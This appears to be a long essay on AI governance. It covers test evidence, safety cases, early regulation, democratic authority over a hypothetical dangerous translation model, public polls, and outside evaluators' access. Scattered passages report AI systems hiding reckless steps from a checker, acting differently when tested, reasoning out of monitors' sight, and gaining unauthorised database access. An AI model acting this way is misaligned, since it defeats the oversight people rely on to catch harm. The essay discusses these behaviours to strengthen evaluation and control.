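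Some leading teams have stopped making full explanation their main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post, Smith and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind describe turning from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems. A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. That team used to aim for a complete account of a network's parts and how they interact. It now prioritises work that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months, such as catching unwanted behaviour as it happens and finding out afterwards what caused it.

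Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check for trouble. This check is getting worse. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reports that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, developers will have to look inside the network to learn things they can now read in the written reasoning.

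A law that required developers to know how a model works before it is used would ban every frontier model. Anyone who wants such a ban should argue for it openly and not present it as a documentation requirement. A regulator could more reasonably ask for partial explanations, such as what drove a model's decision in a particular incident, and treat them as one kind of evidence among several.

### What a clean test record proves

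When developers don't know how a system works, they rely heavily on tests, which provide much better evidence of danger than of safety. CFG's *AI governance challenges part 1*, an article from a Brussels think tank, gives the example of testing whether a model can lie. One lie in a hundred tests is strong evidence that it can, while no lies shows only that it didn't lie in those situations. For this reason, the British government's AI institute has said it will not designate any system "safe".

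We can calculate how much doubt remains after tests that find no failures. Suppose a model fails with probability p on each run and the runs are independent. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest failure rate still consistent with those results at 95% confidence, which is close to 3/n.

| Runs without a failure | Highest rate still consistent with them | Failures at that rate in 100 million uses |
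|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 34 | about 3 million |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 3,300 | about 30,000 |
| 1 million | about 1 in 330,000 | about 300 |
| 300 million | about 1 in 100 million | about 1 |

After 10,000 clean runs, the developer still can't rule out 30,000 failures in 100 million uses. That is the pessimistic end of the range, and the true rate could be zero. The seriousness of the risk also depends on the kind of failure, since 30,000 deleted databases would do far more harm than 30,000 bad restaurant recommendations.

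More testing helps, but slowly, and it takes a lot of computation. Ten thousand runs of an agent, each with a budget of 50 million tokens, would use 500 billion tokens, and cutting the bound by a factor of ten would take ten times as many.

The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which is less certain. Suppose an agent always fails when it meets a certain kind of malicious web page, and one real session in 20,000 includes such a page. If the tests include none, the agent will pass whether it is run 10,000 times or 10 million, and then fail 5,000 times in 100 million real sessions. An attacker who learns about the weakness can raise the failure rate by publishing more of those pages. The assumption also fails if a model behaves better when it recognises a test.

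### Safety cases

If testing alone can't show that a system is safe enough to use, a developer can make a safety case, which also draws on other evidence. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a safety case as the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Some frontier developers already refer to safety cases in their published safety policies.

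Suppose a company wants to let an agent edit its code. The main claim might be that the agent won't cause lasting data loss. Narrower claims support it, each with its own evidence: the agent has no permission to access the backups, a second model checks every command before it runs, and staff can restore the whole system within an hour. The developer has to defend each claim, and a reviewer looks for any that are false or missing.

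This can achieve much more than testing the agent alone. If the agent tries something destructive once in 3,300 tasks, and the checker misses one such attempt in a hundred, a destructive command gets through about once in 330,000 tasks. But this calculation is valid only if the two failures are independent. An agent that disguises its commands will tend to get past the checker when it tries something destructive, and early versions of Claude Mythos Preview occasionally seemed to conceal reckless steps. The claim about the backups is more reliable because it holds whatever the agent is trying to do.

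Safety cases can also fail badly. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although the aircraft type had a recently completed safety case. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave in 2009 found that the people preparing it had assumed the plane was safe, and that the work had become a paperwork exercise. An AI company that writes its own safety case a few days before a planned launch faces the same temptation to assume its system is safe, and competition adds to it. A safety case is much more useful when the reviewer has the power to reject it.

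Often the reviewer will find the argument neither convincing nor clearly wrong. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggests letting the developer release the model with some restrictions and close monitoring if the assessment finds no severe risk but leaves notable uncertainty. After perhaps 12 months without clear evidence of severe risk, the model could move into the lowest risk category.

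That is a sensible compromise on the burden of proof, because a year of real use covers far more situations than any test. But it relies on people noticing and reporting failures, and on the model's tools staying roughly the same. It also does little good if the developer has published the weights, since nobody can then withdraw the model.

### The argument for early rules

Anderljung and colleagues argue in six steps that governments should act before they know how best to do so.

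1. A frontier model may have dangerous capabilities that its developer neither predicted nor detected.
2. Once many people can use a model, the developer can't reliably stop them from doing harm with it, and can't design safeguards for a capability it doesn't know about.
3. Capabilities spread quickly, because people publish, steal or reproduce models, and running a model costs far less than training it.
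4. Rules for known users in sensitive sectors, such as power companies, will therefore miss many of those who could do harm. Rules have to reach the developer, both before and after release.
5. Developers are unlikely to do enough voluntarily.
6. Setting up a regulator takes a long time and AI advances quickly, so governments should begin now.

Events since 2023 support the claim about unexpected capabilities, at least in part. Anthropic says it didn't train Mythos Preview to write exploits, but it found the skill before deciding whether to release the model. How quickly capabilities spread varies more than the argument suggests. Copies of LLaMA, a language model Meta had shared only with approved researchers, were on several websites within a week. Outsiders took about two years to reproduce AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins.

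The claim that developers won't do enough needs more support, and the *International AI Safety Report* provides some. Many harms fall on people other than the developer and its customers, and a company that delays a release for more tests may lose business to a less cautious one. Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview shows that a company can restrain itself, but it doesn't oblige its competitors to do the same.

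If every step is sound, the need for an early start is a good reason to hire experts, write standards and require companies to tell the regulator what they are building. It is a much weaker reason for licensing, which Anderljung and colleagues consider but don't insist on. A government can change a standard fairly easily, but a licensing system is harder to change because licence holders have an interest in keeping it.

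The paper lists many of its own weak points. Regulation could slow useful innovation, drive companies abroad, concentrate power in the few firms with licences, or give governments a power they might abuse. Companies might also shape the rules to suit themselves, which deserves attention here because several of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The scheme also depends on frontier models remaining expensive to build. If millions of people could build one, the paper suggests, governments might do better to regulate use and prepare defences.

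### Collingridge's dilemma and the precautionary principle

The British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

The designers of the early internet built it for a small community whose members trusted one another. Bommasani and colleagues recount that a 1976 academic article already documented 339 computer crimes and explained why existing systems were so hard to secure. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program meant to count the machines on the network. He lost control of it, and it compromised 5 to 10% of them within a day. A court convicted Morris, but the insecure design stayed. Such cases are easier to identify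 in hindsight. A security standard written in 1976 might have closed the gaps, or it might have locked in a clumsy method and slowed the network's growth.

AI models only partly fit Collingridge's pattern. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can restrict or withdraw it overnight, so the technology stays changeable for longer than a motorway does. This no longer holds once the developer publishes the weights, or once hospitals and banks have built their work around the model. Collingridge advised preferring choices that people can easily correct later, which gives governments a reason to act earliest on whatever they couldn't undo in AI.

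The precautionary principle more directly addresses what to do without proof, but it has two very different versions. The weaker Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the United Nations' 1992 environment summit, says only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. The stronger Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and campaigners drafted in 1998, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

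Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids everything, because acting and waiting both carry risks. Releasing Mythos Preview generally, for example, would have given attackers a powerful tool, while withholding it from everyone would have left defenders without a way to find flaws in their own systems before attackers did. A principle that forbids any action with an unproven risk rules out both options. Anthropic gave the model to selected defenders, which may have been right, but nobody could have derived that choice from the principle alone.

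The Rio version survives this objection because it asks for measures that are cost-effective. But then someone has to estimate the costs.

### Speculative harms and the costs of being wrong

Critics of early rules say that the harms are speculative. Bommasani and colleagues reply that evidence includes more than observed damage, since nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great harm. They are right that some harms can be predicted before they happen, but physicists had an excellent theory of nuclear explosions, and there is no comparable theory of what the next AI model will be able to do. Bommasani and colleagues also acknowledge that experts disagree about AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Some expect society-scale harm within months, while others do not expect it for decades.

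That disagreement can determine whether a rule is worth its cost. Suppose a rule costs companies $100 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $50 billion disaster by a fifth. It pays for itself if that chance is above 1%. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand should oppose the rule, while someone who puts it at one in five should consider it a bargain. If the rule also delays useful products worth $1 billion a year, the break-even chance rises to 11%. Lost benefits are therefore a serious objection, and anyone who ignores them will favour too many rules.

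For climate change, economists could at least try to compare the cost of acting with the cost of not acting. The British government's Stern Review put the long-term loss from inaction at 5 to 20% of GDP a year and the cost of cutting emissions at about 1%. Climate scientists had spent decades building and checking the models behind such estimates, but the probabilities given for AI have no such basis.

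It is no longer fair to object that rules about hacking by AI models are speculative. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, notes that models have found and exploited previously unknown flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. That objection still has force against rules about harms that nobody has seen.

Another objection is that early rules lock in bad practice. Some existing rules decide which models to cover by how much computing power went into training. They don't count the computing power a model uses when it answers, which now matters too. A rule that copied one of today's hacking tests, with its low cap on tokens, would likewise lock in an underestimate of how well models can hack.

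Weak rules can also block stronger ones. In 1966, the first warning that US law required on cigarette packets was a single line saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Tobacco companies had lobbied for that instead of a tougher warning, and federal regulation then overrode stronger efforts by the states.

Most of this is an argument about how to write rules. American pesticide law allows conditional approvals and requires regulators to re-examine approved products as the science changes. An AI rule could similarly carry an expiry date, or leave the choice of test to a body that can revise it. Complying with such a rule would still cost money, and the rule might still be wrong, but the mistake would be easier to correct.

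### "Trust but verify"

Another way to handle the evidence dilemma is to write laws whose main purpose is to produce evidence. The California report takes this approach. Governor Gavin Newsom requested it in September 2024, the month he vetoed an earlier bill on frontier AI. Under its motto, "trust but verify", the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices, because they know the most about their models, and gives outsiders the means to check the companies' claims. California's Senate Bill 53 follows this approach by requiring companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Ziosi says it inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

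A reporting duty is useful to a government that doesn't yet know what to require. Even if the feared harms never appear, the government will have learned that, and it can drop the duty more easily than it could dismantle a licensing system.

Verification matters more than trust. Bommasani and colleagues draw on the tobacco and oil industries, where companies' own researchers had good evidence of harm while the companies publicly emphasised doubt. ExxonMobil's scientists, for example, projected global warming with 63 to 83% accuracy. The report doesn't accuse AI companies of the same thing. But Jones Walker, an American law firm, points out that the report builds its policy on trust despite documenting "systemic opacity in key areas" and AI systems that deceive.

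The problem is harder with AI than with tobacco because cigarette companies knew things that they didn't disclose, whereas an AI developer may not know what its model can do. A law can't make a company disclose what it doesn't know, so somebody has to pay for testing that the company wouldn't otherwise have done to find undetected capabilities. Ziosi writes that California still needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem and make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

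Collecting evidence can also delay a decision indefinitely. Tobacco companies, for example, funded researchers who kept calling for more studies. A legislature can guard against this by writing down in advance which findings would lead it to tighten or relax the rules. Otherwise, a "trust but verify" policy only postpones the argument over how much evidence is enough.

### Preparing for surprises

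Resilience is the ability of a society to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. Its advantage as a policy is that it requires the least foresight. A hospital can buy an offline backup without predicting how capable the next model will be, and the backup helps it recover from an attack whether the attacker used a frontier model, an old virus or a stolen password.

The *International AI Safety Report* gives examples of resilience measures for cyberattacks. Regular searches for weaknesses make an attack less likely to succeed, dividing a network into separate parts limits how far the attack spreads, and offline backups allow recovery without paying a ransom. But the report finds little concrete evidence of how well most resilience measures work against harms from AI.

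It also warns that weakness in one system can undo preparation in another. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights remained delayed because airline staff couldn't get to work by road or rail.

Companies and governments have put most of their effort into prevention. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2026), Mengesha attributes this partly to incentives. A company that slows down or pays for standby capacity bears the cost itself, but everyone benefits. Firms also resist committing to what they would do in a crisis because they want to stay flexible. In experiments modelled on climate change, players who had to pool contributions to avoid a disaster stopped cooperating when they didn't know where the danger point was, even though they understood the stakes.

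Mengesha proposes that AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies each file plans with a public registry, saying what they would do in a given scenario and what resources they would commit. Officials could then look for gaps and conflicts before an emergency. Planners would also test each policy against hundreds of possible futures and prefer one that works tolerably in most of them to one that works best in the future they expect. Two agencies that disagree about the chance of a major AI-assisted attack can still agree on who shuts down what if one happens. Because a plan is easy to file and then ignore, the proposal includes bonds that companies would forfeit if they failed to act as promised, though they would have good reason to oppose the bonds.

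Resilience works best against familiar, repairable harms. A hospital that loses its files, for example, can restore them from a backup. Resilience is a poor substitute for prevention when the damage spreads faster than anyone can respond or can't be undone. If someone uses a model to make a new pathogen, stockpiled vaccines against known ones may be useless. Mengesha accepts that prevention should still come first for risks to human survival.

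## Who has a claim to decide

Suppose a firm of eighty people sells an AI model that translates technical manuals. While checking how it handles documents about industrial equipment, an engineer finds that it can also disable the software that runs many power stations. Nobody trained it to do this. Two million people in forty countries use the model, including nurses who rely on it to talk to patients. The firm could withdraw the model, keep selling it but block requests about power stations, retrain it, warn the makers of the station software, or say nothing.

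Better tests would show how reliably the model can do this, but not who should choose among those options. In *Democratic Authority*, the American philosopher David Estlund (2007) defines authority as the moral power to require or forbid actions by giving commands, and distinguishes it from brute power. The firm has the power to decide because it controls the servers, but that control does not establish that it has the authority.

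### Five grounds for authority

People who claim the right to make a decision like this usually appeal to one of five grounds.

- Ownership means that the system is the decider's property, and people may normally use, sell or scrap their property as they like.
- Expertise means understanding the system or the danger better than others do.
- Exposure means standing to suffer if the decision goes wrong.
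- Accountability means having to explain the decision to the public, who can remove the decider.
- Freedom from financial interest means neither gaining nor losing money by the outcome.

None of the likely candidates has all five.

| Candidate | Ownership | Expertise | Exposure | Accountability | No financial interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm | Yes | On the model, not on power stations | Limited to what the firm is worth | To shareholders only | No |
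| Elected government | No | Has to hire it | Through its citizens | Yes | Mostly |
| Independent expert body | No | Yes | Little | Indirect | Yes, if nobody in the industry pays it |
| Randomly chosen citizens | No | Only after briefing | Yes, as a sample of the public | No, nobody can vote them out | Mostly |
| Users | No | On translation | Mainly to losing the translator | No | No, they want a cheap product |

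If ownership determines who decides, the decision belongs to the firm. This works well when the firm wants to stop, because it can take its own model offline within the hour without asking anyone, but badly when the firm wants to carry on. Suppose withdrawal would cost the firm $10 million and its users another $20 million, while staying online brings a 1% chance of a blackout that costs the public $5 billion. The expected damage is $50 million, so the firm should withdraw the model. But if the whole firm is worth $30 million, its shareholders can't lose more than that, so their expected loss from a blackout is only $300,000. Because withdrawal would cost the firm $10 million, owners who consider only money will keep selling.

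If the decision should go to whoever is most accountable to the public, it should go to the elected government. Voters can punish a minister for a blackout, but not for a decision they never hear about, and a government might secretly keep a model that can attack power stations to use against a rival country. A government is also accountable only to its own voters, while the power stations at risk may be abroad.

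If the decision should go to people with no financial interest, randomly chosen citizens have a claim, or perhaps a retired judge. It is sensible to require that whoever decides has no money at stake, but this is a poor reason to choose someone, because anyone who has never heard of the firm qualifies. A reviewer who gains nothing from the translator but would be blamed for a blackout also has a good reason to ban it, regardless of what the nurses lose.

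If exposure to harm gives people a claim to decide, everyone on the electricity grid has a stronger claim than the firm's users. A user mostly risks losing a translator, while people on the grid could lose heating and hospital equipment. Most of them have never heard of the firm, which knows only about its users.

### Whether the public has to consent

A doctor who wants to try a new drug on someone needs that person's informed consent. The argument from consent extends this rule to developers of technology, on the grounds that releasing a system whose effects nobody can predict is an experiment on the people it might harm. Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger proposed this in their textbook *Ethics in Engineering*, first published in 1983.

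The philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, agrees that such releases are experiments, but he doesn't think individual consent can work. The developer often can't identify everyone at risk. If it could, each of them could veto the release, however much everyone else stood to gain. And when the risks are unknown, nobody can give them the information that informed consent requires.

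The veto is a serious problem even if almost everybody would agree. If ten million people depend on the power stations, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of refusing, the chance that nobody refuses is about 1 in 22,000. Asking them would also be dangerous, because the firm can't explain the risk to ten million people without telling potential attackers.

Martin and Schinzinger suggested that a group could consent on behalf of people with similar interests and a similar exposure to the risk. Van de Poel asks whether this group would have to be unanimous. If so, any member could still veto the experiment. If a majority is enough, it's doubtful that this is still informed consent. He prefers a list of sixteen conditions, one of which is approval by "democratically legitimized bodies". Since a majority could still sacrifice a minority, he also requires that people be able to influence the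 experiment and withdraw from it, that the risks and benefits be distributed fairly, and that those who suffer irreversible harm be compensated.

Withdrawal is the hardest of these protections to provide here, because people can stop using the translator but can't easily leave the grid. That makes the other protections more important, especially the ability to stop the experiment for everyone.

The other common objection is that every technology imposes risk. Nobody asks the whole town before opening a bus route, although buses sometimes kill people. Van de Poel answers that a technology is experimental only if people have little experience of operating it. Google Glass, a computer worn like spectacles, was experimental in a way that a bridge of a known design is not. People can also have experience with one aspect of a technology but not another. After more than fifty years of nuclear power,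 engineers know a lot about running reactors and much less about storing waste for 10,000 years. Similarly, the firm may have years of experience with its translator and none with its effect on power stations.

This answers the objection about buses, but not the one about software updates. The definition leaves out how bad the harm could be, so a new recipe chatbot would count as experimental too. A legislature that had to approve every such product would have time for little else. Collective consent is practical only for a short list of serious dangers, and someone would have to decide which dangers belong on it.

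### Whether everyone affected should have a vote

*The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) describes the view that people have democratic rights over a decision because it affects them, so everyone affected should be able to influence it. The book illustrates this with a Neal Stephenson novel in which a Texas billionaire decides on his own to cool the planet by firing sulphur into the atmosphere. Some countries get a milder climate and others get worse storms. If Americans gained overall and supported him, people in the countries that lost would still seem to have a complaint, but they couldn't vote on his plan.

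The political philosopher Robert Goodin takes this furthest. He would give everyone in the world a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might affect them. The test is who might be affected because the actual effects depend on what the deciders choose, so nobody can use those effects to select the deciders beforehand. The nurses suffer if the firm withdraws the translator, and people on the grid may suffer if it doesn't, so both groups would need a say.

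*Proximity Principle, Adieu* (Goodin 2024) explains why countries define electorates by territory. Neighbours used to be the people who affected one another's lives most often, most deeply and most certainly, so giving everyone nearby a vote roughly meant giving everyone affected a vote. Trade, pollution and war now affect people far away, and Goodin concludes that those people should have votes too. His argument applies well to software, since an AI model could disable a power station on another continent.

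Even supporters of the all-affected principle have trouble limiting it. Robert Dahl, the political scientist most associated with it, noted a friend's half-serious suggestion that Latin Americans should vote in US elections. He also saw that people aren't equally affected. In *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, Angell and Huseby (2020) would weight each person's vote by how much the decision affects their interests. If a decision risked a power cut, the vote of a man on a home ventilator would count for more than that of a man who might miss a football match. That seems fair, but somebody would have to set the weights, and people would then dispute who that should be. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that Goodin's wide reading of the principle is the only coherent one, but that it can't draw boundaries between electorates, which was the principle's purpose.

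Goodin says in his chapter that the principle tells us who should vote on matters that people ought to settle by voting, but that we need other principles to determine which matters those are. Being at risk from the translation model therefore doesn't by itself entitle anyone to a referendum on it. Fung and Gray list weaker kinds of influence, such as a right to speak or a requirement that the decider review the effects on everyone concerned. These are much easier to provide, and a representative of the grid's customers could exercise them in private without alerting attackers.

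### Whether knowing best is enough

Letting experts decide has an obvious appeal when the subject is power-station software. Estlund repeats an ancient argument for it, that nothing could be stupider than holding a vote on a life-and-death medical decision.

David Estlund replies that a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, not from the doctor's knowledge. Knowing what should be done is not enough to give someone the right to rule, and he calls the assumption that it is the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Even if one religion were true and its priests knew best how people should live, few people of other faiths would accept that this gave the priests a right to govern them.

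Estlund accepts that experts exist and that some political decisions are better than others. But he proposes that a claim to rule must be acceptable to all points of view except disqualified ones, such as those of people who simply want to dominate others. Reasonable people can doubt almost any claim that a particular group knows best, so such claims fail. One reason for doubt, which he gives in *The Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), is that an educated group may share some other trait that distorts its judgement. People can reasonably worry about this before anyone has identified the trait. For AI engineers, an obvious candidate is their financial interest, since most of them earn their living from the product.

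He also thinks fairness alone isn't enough, because tossing a coin is fair and nobody would accept laws made that way. His model for democratic authority is the jury. A jailer must release a defendant whom the jury acquits, even if the jury was wrong, and part of the reason is that trials are much better than chance at finding the truth. He argues that democracy has authority on similar terms.

The economist Bryan Caplan objected, in Cato Unbound's *The Bossy Majority* (2006), that majorities boss people around too, and without knowing better. He added in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is a more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us". Estlund replied that bosses can be legitimate, but not because they know best. Caplan's point about ignorance is still fair, and Jason Brennan develops it in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*.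 Brennan argues that citizens have a right to have power over them exercised competently, and that universal suffrage violates this right. He concedes that rule by the competent seems to fail Estlund's acceptability test, but thinks it is less unjust than universal suffrage.

A decision about power stations should involve people who understand them, whether or not Brennan's conclusion about voting is right. But the relevant expertise is divided. The firm's engineers know the model, while grid engineers know how long a station takes to restart. Neither group has special knowledge of how many nurses' conversations are worth a one-in-a-thousand chance of a blackout, because that is a question of value. *Authority and Expertise* makes the related point about politics in general that citizens either have no reason to adopt a policy of obeying experts, or have reason to obey different ones.

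An independent expert body can still have authority if an elected legislature grants it. Aviation regulators, for example, are appointed for their knowledge, but their right to ground aircraft comes from a law that the legislature can repeal. Estlund's argument counts against a firm that claims the right to decide because its staff are the cleverest, but not against experts whose authority is delegated in this way.

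### What the public wants

If public approval matters, opinion polls are relevant. The AP-NORC Center polled 2,140 American adults in late September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said the pace was too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 27% said it was "about right" and 8% "too slow". About eight in ten called it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, and about half said the same of promoting innovation.

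Question wording can change such results a lot, so Max Roser (2026) compared five surveys for the research website Our World in Data in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*. He used only surveys that recruit people at random. The table gives four of the five, plus figures from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* and Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*.

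| Survey, 2026 | What it asked about | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | Whether growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited | 52% | 9% |
| Gallup and Bentley University, May | Whether AI does more harm or more good | Nearly 40% | 9% |
| Annenberg, June and July | AI's effect on the United States over the next decade | 42% | 17% |
| Quinnipiac, March | Whether AI will do more harm or more good | 55% | 34% |

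Offering a middle answer affects the results. In the Pew survey, 37% chose it, which helps explain why so few chose the positive answer. The negative answer still led in every survey, including the fifth, by Ipsos, in which 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good".

A second Quinnipiac poll, in September, asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" and 73% said they were somewhat or very concerned. Roser takes this to mean that most Americans believe the risk exists. That's probably right, though the wording makes it easy to express concern. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million could still be somewhat concerned about what AI "could potentially" do.

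None of these questions is about who should decide, and the closest evidence is mixed. Annenberg found that 65% think the government has done "too little" to regulate AI. But the University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI’s Societal Impact* describes a Pew study in which 67% had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI, and 59% had little or none that companies would develop it responsibly. If both surveys are accurate, at least 32% of Americans want the government to regulate AI more but have little or no confidence that it can. Politicians can't easily claim a mandate either, since 39% in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party to handle AI well.

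People outside the United States are also exposed to these systems. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports a Gallup survey in which positive feelings about AI outnumbered negative ones in 34 of 37 countries. Voters in a worldwide vote of the kind Goodin favours might well be friendlier to developers than American voters alone.

### Citizens' panels

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, selected at random to resemble the wider population, who hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. A poll records what people think before they have looked into a subject, whereas assembly members can learn enough to form a considered view without acquiring a financial interest in the subject.

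Several groups have held citizens' assemblies on AI or called for them. In 2025 the EPFL AI Center, part of a Swiss technical university, held one in French-speaking Switzerland. Its members met for four full days and drew up proposals for the political authorities. An Irish parliamentary committee included a citizens' assembly among 85 recommendations, according to SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report*. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a report that calls for a permanent assembly for Britain. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) proposes a global assembly, independent of companies and national governments, to set the pace of development.

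In May 2026, California opened an online consultation, Engaged California, to every resident. The results appeared in October, and *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the three most popular themes: holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how AI can be used safely. Since participants chose to take part, they probably care more about AI than most Californians.

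Governments have so far shown little sign of acting on any of this. The governor's office says the Californian recommendations "will help guide policy decisions". It also mentions the state's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53, but that law predates the recommendations, so it can't be a response to them. The clearest case of anyone acting is Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* project of 2023, which asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a model on the result. However, it was a research model, and Anthropic chose the question put to participants.

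Ireland's parliament asked a citizens' assembly to consider abortion in 2016 and arranged in advance to respond to its report. In a 2018 referendum, voters repealed the constitutional ban. Ireland's experience suggests that an assembly on AI would need a similar commitment from someone with the power to carry out its advice. Landemore's global assembly would find this especially hard to get, because it is designed to be independent of every government that could enforce its decisions.

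An assembly could not help on the afternoon the engineer makes her discovery, because the firm would have to act while the assembly's members were still being briefed. It could be much more useful a year earlier, by considering what risk of a blackout the public would accept in return for a useful product.

### The Senate letter and the case for developers

On 16 September 2026, twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to the leaders of the US Senate, asking Congress to empower "the government, not AI companies" to set binding safety standards for advanced AI. The signatories ranged from Consumer Reports to the conservative Institute for Family Studies. The letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) posted on its website, also asks for mandatory independent audits and minimum federal standards that states can exceed.

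Its argument rests on accountability and financial interest. Companies have begun to disclose more voluntarily, but the signatories point out that the companies still decide what to disclose. The signatories cite that summer's incidents involving groups of AI agents, and whistleblowers' accounts, as evidence that companies can't be left to write their own rules. The argument is strong in the translation case, because the firm could say nothing and nobody outside would know there had been a decision to make.

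The best case for letting developers lead rests on knowledge and speed more than on ownership. A developer's engineers understand the model and can change it in a day, while a government standard may take years to write and end up describing a model that no longer exists. There is also a respectable argument for learning by trial and error. Van de Poel traces it to thinkers such as Charles Lindblom, who thought societies mostly have to proceed in small steps and correct their mistakes, and Aaron Wildavsky, who warned that trying to prevent every foreseeable risk can leave people worse at handling the ones they didn't foresee. Developers have sometimes shown restraint without a law requiring it, as Anthropic did when it held back Claude Mythos Preview. President Trump opposes slowing AI development because he thinks China would gain an advantage.

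These arguments support less than they appear to. Trial and error works only if someone notices the errors and is willing to stop the trial, and the firm earns money as long as the trial continues. The firm's knowledge is a reason to make it explain the model to whoever decides. The argument about China doesn't give developers a claim to decide, because if an elected president weighs the danger and leaves companies alone, their freedom comes from a public decision that a later president or Congress can reverse. Ortutay and Sanders report that some leaders of frontier companies have themselves called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up.

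The developers' case does justify letting the firm reduce the danger immediately, and nobody should have to wait for a regulator before taking a model offline. But the firm should not decide whether to put the model back online, because it would collect the revenue while people on the grid carried most of the risk. That decision should belong to a body that answers to the public, consults power-station engineers as well as the firm's own, and can refuse permission.

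The letter is weakest on how the government would carry out its role. It doesn't say which agency would write the standards or where that agency would find its experts. No agency could have written a test in advance for a translation model that disables power stations, but one could have required any firm that unexpectedly finds such a capability to stop and report it.

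## Decisions about how systems are studied

A firm can report a dangerous capability only after somebody has found it. In the translation example, an engineer came across the power-station skill while checking something else. Outsiders also search frontier models for such skills, but the developer largely decides how closely they can look because it controls the model, the training records and everyone's accounts.

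### Depths of access

Suppose a researcher outside the translation firm suspects that its model can disable power-station software. With the public access that any customer has, she can ask the model to attack a simulated station. If it refuses, she can't tell whether it lacks the skill or the firm has trained it to refuse. If she can test a copy without safeguards and it succeeds, she knows the model has the skill. If the copy fails, the model may still have the skill, but she knows that safeguards didn't cause the failure.

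To find out how the model does it, she needs access to the model's weights and the calculations they produce for a given input. She also needs the training records to find out whether the firm intended or foresaw the skill. These records include the data, the behaviour that training rewarded, any forecasts staff wrote beforehand, and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). If they show that the firm trained the model on thousands of power-station manuals and rewarded it for rewriting the software they describe, the firm will have difficulty arguing that the skill was unintended.

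| Depth of access | Who has it | Kind of capability it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| Public access | Anyone who accepts the developer's terms | Undetected, though refusals hide a lot |
| Access without safeguards | The developer and testers it selects | Undetected |
| Internal workings | The developer, testers it selects, and everyone if it publishes the weights | Unexplained |
| Training records | The developer and a few evaluators working inside it | Unintended and unpredicted |

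A researcher can have one kind of deep access without the others. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can strip out the safeguards and study the network, but the developer usually keeps its training data and forecasts private. Outsiders may discover a capability, and even partly explain it, without learning whether the developer intended it.

OpenAI has let outside teams test early checkpoints with their own methods since GPT-4, but until recently outside testers often saw only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether models deceive their developers, gives three reasons why testing only the final checkpoint isn't enough. A model may do serious damage inside the company long before release, and it may recognise that it is being tested. Many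 risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model, which testers can't learn by questioning the model.

Some evaluators have already had access to much more than the finished model. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* by METR, a non-profit evaluator, participating developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR could read the models' raw reasoning, and the companies told it how they used and monitored AI internally. For a 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees, but it still depended on the company to pick the right documents.

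### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator can in principle look for the documents itself. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. The two companies have since acted rather differently.

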